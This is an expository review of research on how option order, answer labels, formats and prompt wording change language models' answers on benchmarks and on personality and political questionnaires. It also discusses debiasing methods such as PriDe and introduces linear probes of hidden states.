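The share of answers that go to each letter doesn't show how often a model flips. Suppose one model flips on 20 questions in 100, and 40% of its answers to those questions are A, with 20% for each other letter. Another flips on only four questions in 100 but always chooses A on them. If their remaining answers are spread evenly over the four letters, both models choose A 28% of the time and each other letter 24% of the time, although the first flips five times as often. A model that flips often can even choose all four letters equally often, if its preferences on different questions cancel out. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that insensitivity to order guarantees that there is no positional bias, but the reverse does not hold.

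### Early findings on option order

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They reordered the options, using the correct answers to find the orders that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. The gap between the two ranged from about 13 percentage points for GPT-4 to almost 75 for InstructGPT, both on logical deduction.

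These gaps come from a search for the worst case. On abstract algebra, InstructGPT scored 33% in the original order, not much above chance, and reordering could lower its accuracy to 2% or raise it to 72%. Random guessing would produce a similar range, because with enough orders a guesser would get nearly every question right at least once and wrong at least once.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that a flip requires both uncertainty between the top two or three options and a positional bias that decides between them. For example, one question in their data asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive", which might make a person hesitate too. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions that had flipped. That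 figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions that stayed stable, but later work supports their explanation.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models by moving every correct answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 60.9% to 74.2%.

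To separate label bias from position bias, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the labels, so that the option at the top of the list might be C, and then removed them. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU varied with which letter was correct, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. The researchers concluded that label bias was the main cause of this variation and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

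But removing the labels also changed how the models answered, which may explain some of the improvement. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the harness switched to comparing the likelihoods of the options. In two Llama-2 models, the imbalance on MMLU rose slightly without the labels.

### PriDe: estimating and removing the label prior

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to two things multiplied together:

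P(letter | question, order) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option under that letter)

The prior is how much the model favours the letter whatever stands beside it, and the belief is how much it favours the option's content. PriDe estimates the prior and divides it out:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each one under every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Each option has stood under each letter once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for every letter. What remains is the logarithm of the prior plus a constant.
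3. Apply softmax to turn these averages into a prior for each question, then average the priors over the sample.
4. Run every remaining question once, in its original order, and divide each letter's probability by that letter's prior. The largest result is the corrected answer.

The method doesn't need to know any correct answers. Here is how the last step might work on the planet question for a model that favours A:

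| | A, Saturn | B, Jupiter | C, Neptune | D, Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 52% | 30% | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated prior | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Observed divided by prior | 1.30 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Corrected probability | 35% | 41% | 15% | 9% |

The recorded answer changes from Saturn to Jupiter. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, and that the new answer had usually ranked second before the change, as in this example.

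Ok and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. It roughly halved how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, but it removed almost none of the flips. PriDe assumes that every question shares one letter prior and that the order of the options never affects the model's belief about their content. If both were true, dividing out the prior would leave no flips. Most flips must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as a letter preference that differs from question to question, or a belief that shifts when the options move.

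One can also ask each question in one order and its reverse, multiply the two probabilities for each option, and choose the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips. Part of the reduction came from questions where the model now chose the same wrong option in both orders, so a lower flip rate does not by itself mean a better model.

Answers flipped more often when the top two options were close. Between a question that flips and one that doesn't, from the same model and benchmark, the one that flips has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The pattern held even among questions the model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just reflect hard questions flipping more. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suspicion about uncertainty, although Ok and colleagues relied mainly on first-token scoring, which may not match what a chat model would write.

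### Option order in newer models

Leading models now rarely flip on questions they can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with the options shuffled. Ku also asked every question five times to see how often all five answers agreed. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Questions whose correctness changed | Questions with five identical answers |
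|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 35.3% |

The small distilled model changed its answer on almost 30% of the questions, but chance could explain most of that. Its five answers to the same prompt disagreed on 64.7% of questions. When five answers do not all agree, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ, so two runs of the same prompt would give different answers on at least 26% of all questions. The changes also went about equally often in each direction, with 150 from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right.

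GPT-5's result partly reflects how easy the test was. A model that misses one question in a hundred has little room to change its answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba (2026) in which position bias in four commercial models was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a ceiling effect hid the bias.

The bias reappears on questions with no correct answer, which avoid the ceiling. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presents models with security crises and randomises the order of the options. A GPT model chose the second of two options in 61.8% of about 6,700 answers on arms control, whereas a model unaffected by position would choose it about half the time. Moving an option from first to second therefore raises its probability of being chosen by about 24 percentage points on average. On another set of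 two-option questions, the same model split 50.1% to 49.9% between the positions, so a bias measured on one topic may be absent on another.

Hiding the question is another way to keep the model from using its knowledge. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with 400 legal questions and moved the correct answer to each position in turn. GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first position, whichever set of symbols labelled the options. That looks like a position bias, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a label bias in older models.

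The direction of the bias varies between models too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked models to grade texts on a five-point scale and reordered the descriptions of the five grades. GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first description, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B leaned towards the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Averaging the grades over balanced orders never reduced their agreement with human grades, but it detectably improved agreement in only eight of 12 comparisons, mainly for the models with the strongest bias.

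Reasoning before answering may reduce the effect of option order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the performance of reasoning models varies less than that of other models when the relevant document moves within a long prompt, though reordering documents is a different test from reordering options.

Small models are still sensitive to the order of options, and compressing them makes them more so. In *Bits or permutations?*, Qwen3-0.6B chose a different option between two orders 42% of the time at the usual precision, and 64% of the time after its parameters were rounded to four bits. Averaging over several orders also gives a better idea of how far to trust an answer. Qwen3-1.7B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 91%, but only 67% of its answers were correct. After averaging over four orders, the average probability was 80% and 71% of answers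 were correct.

### Labels, tokens and attention

Changing the labels without moving the options can have an even larger effect. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images. They used 48 formats, combining four sets of labels (capitals, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals), four ways of punctuating a label and three ways of separating options. They also rotated the options so that position bias could not explain the results. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LLaVA-OV ranked second-last in one format and first in another, and its accuracy differed by almost 50 points between the two.

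Rosenthal and colleagues traced part of the effect to the tokenizer. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain token "A", which the model has to output, never appears in the prompt. They compared formats that include the plain token with formats that don't. They also measured how similar the model's input vectors for "(A" and "A" were (1 means they point in the same direction).

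| Model | Similarity of "(A"-type token to plain label | Change in accuracy when the plain label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4% |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.27 | −30.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9% |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2% |

The seventh model, Gemma-3, has a tokenizer that always keeps the label separate, and its accuracy varied least across formats. These results are good evidence for the output-mapping account, because the picture, the question and the options stayed the same, and the models mostly failed when they had to produce a symbol that was missing from their input.

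The similarity scores explain less. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that a fused token does harm when it is unlike the plain label, but Phi-3.5 had the lowest similarity and lost only 5%. Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing, although its score was close to Qwen2-VL's. It may have learned in later layers to treat the two tokens as equivalent.

Rosenthal and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Some heads attend strongly to the option labels and seem to copy one of them into the answer. For each set of labels, they measured the gap in attention between the two labels these heads attended to most. Label sets with a wider gap gave higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 on two datasets.

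That correlation was computed from only four label sets in one dataset and five in the other. With four data points, a correlation as strong as 0.93 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The accuracies on A-OKVQA also differed by less than two percentage points, from 85.7% to 87.6%, so this mechanism accounts for much smaller effects than the tokenizer does. To show that the heads cause the choice of letter, researchers have to change them, as the interventions in a later section do.

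Newer models are more stable, but changing the format can still change their scores. On V*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Removing the options is a bigger change. Rosenthal and colleagues compared how their models ranked on multiple-choice questions with how they ranked when answering the same questions in their own words. On A-OKVQA the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. On two other datasets the correlation was 0.52 and 0.67.

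This does not necessarily mean that the models' decisions are unstable, because a list of options gives a model information. The model can rule options out, pick out the one that differs from the rest, or work out an approximate answer and choose the nearest option. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options without the question. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%.

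The models' written reasoning suggests how they did it. Some guessed the missing question and then answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when this led to a correct answer, and 9% when the answer was wrong. Other strategies were shallower. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was which could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, so the engine was correct. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with "gas stove", the model chose the bottle. Reordering the options would not remove clues like these, because they come from the options' content.

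In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 670 atmospheric science problems to measure how much answer options help a model with calculations. In one version, the model chose from four options. In the other, it had to write a program to compute the answer, which counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference.

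| Model | Choosing an option | Computing the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% | 34.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 44.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 30.5 points |

Across six models, the difference between multiple-choice and computed-answer scores was 30 to 45 points. Ran and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. To correct for guessing among four options, they replaced each multiple-choice score *p* with (*p* − ¼) / (1 − ¼), which lowers GPT-5.5's 80.1% to 73.5%. They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the reference. Together, these changes reduced the difference to 20 to 39 points. Finally, they dropped problems with faulty reference answers, which came from 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems, and the difference fell to 12 to 27 points.

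The correction for guessing assumes that a model either can compute the answer or picks at random among all four options. Suppose a model can compute 40% of the answers and can rule out two wrong options on each remaining problem. Guessing between the other two options will add 30 points, for a score of 70%. The formula will lower this only to 60%, which is 20 points above the share the model can compute. A gap of the size that Ran and colleagues found could come from elimination alone.

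In their examples, a model often computed the same wrong value in both versions but got the multiple-choice version right by choosing the nearest option, sometimes after remarking that its own result was not on the list. Its calculation was stable in these cases, so the difference in score came from the options. Some of the remaining difference comes from problems with several parts, where a single letter could earn the mark even if the model's program got one part wrong. The stronger models scored within about three points of their program-based results when they answered a separate set of problems in prose, so having to write a program probably explains little of the gap for them.

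Free answers are not always harder. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on real patient cases that doctors had selected for being deceptive. Six of the scenarios came in both formats, with the same patient and images. This gave 42 pairs of verdicts:

| | Passed free response | Failed free response |
|---|---|---|
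| **Passed multiple choice** | 2 | 6 |
| **Failed multiple choice** | 10 | 24 |

In 16 of the 42 pairs (38%), the verdict flipped between formats. Sharma and colleagues conclude from the confidence interval, 25% to 53%, that format has a real effect, since the interval excludes zero. But some verdicts would flip by chance even if the format stayed the same, and with one conversation per case and format, the data can't show how many.

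The table instead suggests that, on these cases, a system's multiple-choice result did not predict whether its free answer would be acceptable. If passing in one format were unrelated to passing in the other, we would expect 15.4 flips, almost exactly the number observed.

A single case of degeneration in the neck produced six of the ten instances in which a system passed with a free answer but failed with options. All seven systems passed that case with a free answer, and only one passed with options. The wrong options may have caused the failures. Sharma and colleagues took several of them from wrong answers that the systems had volunteered, so the list could mislead a model as easily as help it. The standards for passing also differed. A free answer had to describe acceptable care, while a multiple-choice answer needed the right option and sound reasoning. A later section covers a similar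 dispute over answer formats in medical triage.

### Training on several formats

If a model knows a fact but can give it only in some formats, practice with other formats should help without teaching it the fact again. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), using 11,842 multiple-choice questions. They used language models to rewrite each question as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question, with three paraphrases per format. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The training and test questions were different.

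| GLM4-9B, a small open model | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Extra multiple-choice training only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| 30% of training questions in all formats | 90.2% | 17.8% | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| All training questions in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 34.2% |

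The two middle rows used equal amounts of training data, so the difference in their results came from the variety of formats. Multiple-choice practice noticeably improved only multiple-choice scores. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Full training raised the share of problems it solved in all four formats from 6.7% to 13.4%, while multiple-choice practice raised it only to 6.8%. For a larger model, GLM4-32B, the share rose from 26.0% to 31.1%.

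The low figures overstate how often a model knows an answer but can't express it. A guess on a true-or-false statement is right half the time, so many questions count as solved in that format through luck. A model also can't solve more questions in all four formats than in its hardest one. For GLM4-9B, the hardest was filling in the blank, where it solved 24.8%, so that was its maximum for all four. Before training, it solved about half of that maximum, and after full training about 60% of a higher maximum. Human checkers also judged that only 92% of the rewrites kept the original answer.

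Since the test questions were new, the gain probably came from better use of what the model already knew. Part of it may come from wording, because practice on open questions may lead the model to give shorter, clearer answers that the LLM judges accept more readily. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy on open questions only from 23.4% to 24.6%, and on true-or-false questions from 62.1% to 62.3%.

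## Questionnaires on opinions, values and personality

Unlike most of the tests so far, a question about whether the rich pay too much tax has no answer key, so accuracy can't show whether a prompt edit did any harm. Scoring replies by their meaning still helps establish what a model said, since the first-token answers that Wang, Ma and colleagues studied often differed from the answers the models wrote out. But it can't show whether the model would take the same position if the question were presented differently.

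*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes how much a question's formatting can affect the answers. GPT models had seemed to share human preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. When other researchers renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed.

### Reliability and validity

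Psychologists call a questionnaire *reliable* if it gives consistent results and *valid* if its scores reflect the trait it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms no matter who stands on it is reliable but not valid, because its reading doesn't depend on the person's weight.

Researchers check *test-retest reliability* by giving the same respondents the same questionnaire twice, and *parallel-forms reliability* by comparing answers to two versions that ask for the same thing in different ways. A retest is less informative for a model than for a person. As *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) points out, people's moods and circumstances change between sessions, while rerunning a model measures only the randomness of its sampling. Parallel forms more closely resemble the meaning-preserving edits in earlier sections.

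The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, includes the statement "The rich are too highly taxed". The table shows how three imaginary models might respond to four versions of it.

| Version | Disagrees with the statement | Picks the last option | Agrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, from A (strongly disagree) to D (strongly agree) | B, disagree | D, strongly agree | C, agree |
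| Numbers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) | 2, disagree | 4, strongly agree | 3, agree |
| Reversed, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree) | 3, disagree | 4, strongly disagree | 2, agree |
| Opposite statement ("The rich are taxed too little"), numbers as in the second row | 3, agree | 4, strongly agree | 3, agree |

All three models would give the same answer again if retested on any single version, and switching the option labels from letters to numbers doesn't distinguish them either. Reversing the scale reveals which model picks the last option, just as rotating the options does for a factual question. Only asking about the opposite statement reveals which model agrees with everything, and even that check is imperfect, because someone who thinks taxes are about right could disagree with both statements.

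A model that passed all these checks would have given a reliable answer to one item. A researcher who wants to know whether the answer is valid also needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as the position the model takes when asked to draft a speech about tax.

### Reliability studies

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 17 models, most of them small and now outdated, on 693 yes-or-no items adapted from 39 psychological questionnaires. Some of their prompt edits changed only the layout. Others replaced "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False", swapped the order of the two labels, or reversed the meaning of the statement, which should reverse the answer.

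When the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon, Llama-2-13B kept its original answer on only 2% of items. Almost all the apparent changes were missing answers, since only 3% of its replies to that version began with a valid answer. Changes of opinion would not explain such a low figure, because a model answering at random would keep about half its answers. GPT-4 kept 88% to 95% of its answers across the layout edits.

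Reversing the statement was the hardest test. Of the 15 models that could follow the format, ten scored near chance or worse. A model that always says yes will pass when the labels change order but fail completely when the statement is reversed. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL scored at least 60% on all four tests of content, a lenient standard given that chance is 50%.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, suspected that questionnaires written for people were part of the problem. They built TRAIT, a set of 8,000 questions that each describe a situation and offer four courses of action, two suited to someone high in a trait and two to someone low in it. The table compares TRAIT with two human questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The three sensitivity columns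 show how often answers changed, averaged over eight models.

| Questionnaire | Different instruction template | Different option order | Paraphrased question | Refusals in free-text replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI (44 items) | 37.2% | 62.0% | 22.9% | 53.9% |
| IPIP-NEO-PI (300 items) | 44.5% | 62.3% | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| TRAIT | 31.6% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 3.1% |

Asking about concrete situations nearly eliminated refusals and halved the effect of option order, but it did not reduce the effect of paraphrasing. The smaller effect of option order may come partly from the answer scale, because on the human questionnaires a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" may count as a change.

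Lee and colleagues also placed each personality description in five different situations. For agreeableness, the models' five answers split three to two in 52% of cases, close to the 62.5% expected from coin tosses. For narcissism, all five answers pointed the same way in 61% of cases, compared with about 6% for coin tosses. Changing the situation changes the meaning of the prompt, so it is not a harmless edit. But the difference between the two traits suggests that a model can be consistent on one trait and close to random on another.

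In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. As a baseline, they had 150 Americans answer both the original and reworded statements, because people also change some answers when a statement is reworded. The models' reliability was acceptable when they reworded items or changed the final punctuation mark, but it dropped sharply when they reversed the answer scale, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

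### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

The most thorough test of newer models comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires, along with tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They describe each answer as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise

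Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale and *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait. The response bias *b* is a tendency to give high or low answers whatever the item says. The sign *k* is +1 for items where a high answer shows more of the trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and −1 for reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". Half the difference between the two kinds of answer gives the trait, and their average gives the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5:

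| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait: 3 + (first − second)/2 | Bias: average − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm respondent | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Respondent who agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

If a questionnaire contained only items like "I worry about things", a respondent who agrees with everything would look neurotic. Their answers would also be consistent with one another, so the questionnaire would look reliable.

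By this formula, if respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on ordinary items will score low on reversed ones, so the correlation *ρ* between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, *ρ* will be positive. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2. For neuroticism, *ρ* was −0.82 among about 21,000 people, a bias share of 9%, and +0.68 among the models, a bias share of 84%. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

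Bias also explains why models can look consistent. Meyer and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well a questionnaire's items agree, with a maximum of 1. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. The agreement disappeared on questionnaires with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items.

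These shares describe differences between models, so bias could account for most of the variation even if each model's character were stable. This would happen if developers had trained every model to have the same calm, agreeable character, because the traits would then hardly vary between models. Such a shared character can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint of the scale instead of at the desirable end.

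The panel was also mostly open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five of these gave every personality item the same number. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased. Their bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice a typical person's on openness and extraversion.

### No view, or a view that forced choice hides

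Researchers interpret unstable answers in two ways. The model may have no underlying view, so its answer depends on the format. Or it may have a consistent position that it expresses when it can answer freely but that a forced choice distorts.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, provide evidence relevant to both unstable decisions and formatting effects. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and no neutral option, and most earlier studies had told models to pick an answer. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models in the study never picked an answer. The researchers examined 100 invalid replies from ten models and found that 95 emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

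Röttger and colleagues then focused on two models that usually complied when told to choose, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They tried ten wordings of the request at temperature zero. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". They also asked for free text, such as a blog post, and had GPT-4 classify its position.

| Number of statements, out of 62 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
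|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers across ten wordings, multiple choice | 14 | 23 |
| Contradictory answers across ten wordings, free text | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 23 | 19 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

All 42 answers that reversed between formats went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. Random instability would have produced reversals in both directions, so the models must have tended to agree in multiple choice, to disagree in free text, or both.

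Asking for free-text answers reduced the contradictions, but this is weak evidence that such answers reveal a firmer view. In a hand-labelled sample, 79% of the free-text replies disagreed with the statement, and a model that disagrees with nearly everything will look stable under any wording. The free-text prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so its answers were not fully unconstrained.

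Testing a model on opposite statements can help to separate a view from a habit of answering, as it did for Meyer and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hartmann and colleagues that gave GPT-3.5 a negated version of the test. The model scored much closer to the political centre but stayed on the left and libertarian side. So a habit of answering probably exaggerated the leaning, but it did not create all of it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by Rozado, that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires.

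The size of the leaning is much less stable. Rewording the request moved GPT-3.5 on the Political Compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found similar instability in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 180 international survey questions, they reversed the answer scale or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, 0.114. That benchmark is low because national averages smooth out the variation among individuals. A better one would be how far individual people's answers shift between the two versions.

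Another experiment by Khan and colleagues is the best evidence that forced choice can mislead. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found such a ranking with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

If the model was close to a tie on each pair, forcing it to choose would make slight preferences look like a ranking. However, a neutral option can also hide a preference. A developer may have trained the model to avoid such comparisons, so it might choose the neutral option but still favour one country when dividing a budget.

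*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that models have stable views. The study used about 8,000 questions on topics from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. Large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were at least as consistent as people across paraphrases and related questions, and fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open answers. They were less consistent on controversial topics.

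The consistency measure favours the models over people. It compares a model's probabilities for each answer, so a move from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes" counts as a small change even though the preferred answer flips. People gave a single answer each time, so any flip counted as a complete reversal. A model that gave every question a 50% chance of "yes" would score as perfectly consistent despite favouring neither answer.

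The difference between controversial and uncontroversial topics is also uncertain. In the American questions, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions and 65% of the controversial ones. A model that answered yes to everything would therefore appear more consistent on the uncontroversial topics.

The opposing evidence also has limits. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which correcting survey answers for option order and labels moved them towards an even spread over the options. A model with no view on those questions would be expected to answer this way, but it could still have stable views on others. Röttger and colleagues found that the two models they tested kept the same position on some statements under every wording. The results fit a mixture of firm and unsettled answers better than uniformly firm or uniformly unsettled ones. Each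 format distorts answers in its own way, so some researchers now use both, as in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias.

### Stable patterns across rewritten decisions

Like total accuracy, a pattern across many decisions can be stable even if individual decisions are not. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. They also checked that the combined probability of "yes" and "no" was above 99% on average.

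The discrimination score is the log odds of a "yes" for a person minus the log odds for an otherwise identical 60-year-old white man. If the man has a 50% chance of a yes, a person with a score of +1 has a 73% chance. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and to disfavour older people.

Tamkin and colleagues then rewrote the prompts in several styles, including a formal bulleted list, a list of pros and cons, an emotional plea and a sloppy version with typos and missing words. The direction of the discrimination stayed the same in every style, but the discrimination scores were larger in the emotional version and smaller in the bulleted list.

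This result doesn't require each decision to survive the rewriting. Suppose a woman's score is +0.5 in two styles, but one style makes approval less likely for everyone:

| | Chance of "yes" for the man | Chance of "yes" for the woman | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original style | 45% | 57% | 0.5 |
| Stricter style | 30% | 41% | 0.5 |

The more likely answer for the woman changes from yes to no, but the measured discrimination stays the same. An auditor looking for bias would call the result robust, but the woman would care that she lost the loan because of a change in writing style.

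One of the rewrites added coded phrases such as "clean-cut all-American type" to test whether the model would respond to hints of prejudice, so it was not a harmless edit.

### Consistent self-descriptions and actual behaviour

A model's questionnaire answers can be very stable and still predict its behavior poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) replaced human personality items with 300 items about language models' habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. About half of the direct items were reverse-scored. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and scores from separate batches of runs correlated at 0.965 or higher.

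Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had people rate a sample of them for the same habits. The average correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings was only 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain this. For guardedness (caution and refusals), the ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models.

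The format mattered even among the questionnaire items. Some items asked models directly about their habits, and others gave a scenario with four options. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Jung and colleagues also found a gap between questionnaires and behaviour. They compared sexism scores with the wording of reference letters for men and women, and racism scores with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. Models with lower sexism or racism scores did not behave better on these tasks, and in some correlations lower scores went with worse behaviour. Training a model to reject openly sexist statements may do little to change the adjectives it uses in a letter. But the letter test measured sexism crudely, by counting words from fixed lists.

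Validity also depends on what the answers are used for. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a 68-item workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. Switching the survey between Lithuanian and English moved answers by only 0.26 points on average, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.89, so the models did fairly well on this parallel-forms check.

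The synthetic answers were still a poor substitute for the employees' own. A simple classifier could almost always tell the two apart, and statistical models trained on the synthetic answers predicted real people's outcomes less accurately than guessing the average. The best language model matched the human data about as well as a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers.

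## Probes of hidden states

In the planet example from the first section, a typo makes a model answer Saturn instead of Jupiter. The answer letter doesn't show whether the model misread the question or read it correctly but chose the wrong planet. Researchers can use a probe to look for an answer before the letter appears. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information, such as the correct option or the truth of a statement, from the model's hidden states.

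### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at one token and one layer, and attaches a label to each. The model itself does not change. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give every possible label a score:

score(label) = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Softmax turns the probe's scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights until the right labels get high probabilities. If a hidden state has 4,000 numbers, a probe with four labels has about 16,000 weights, which is enough to memorise a small training set, so only its results on new questions are informative.

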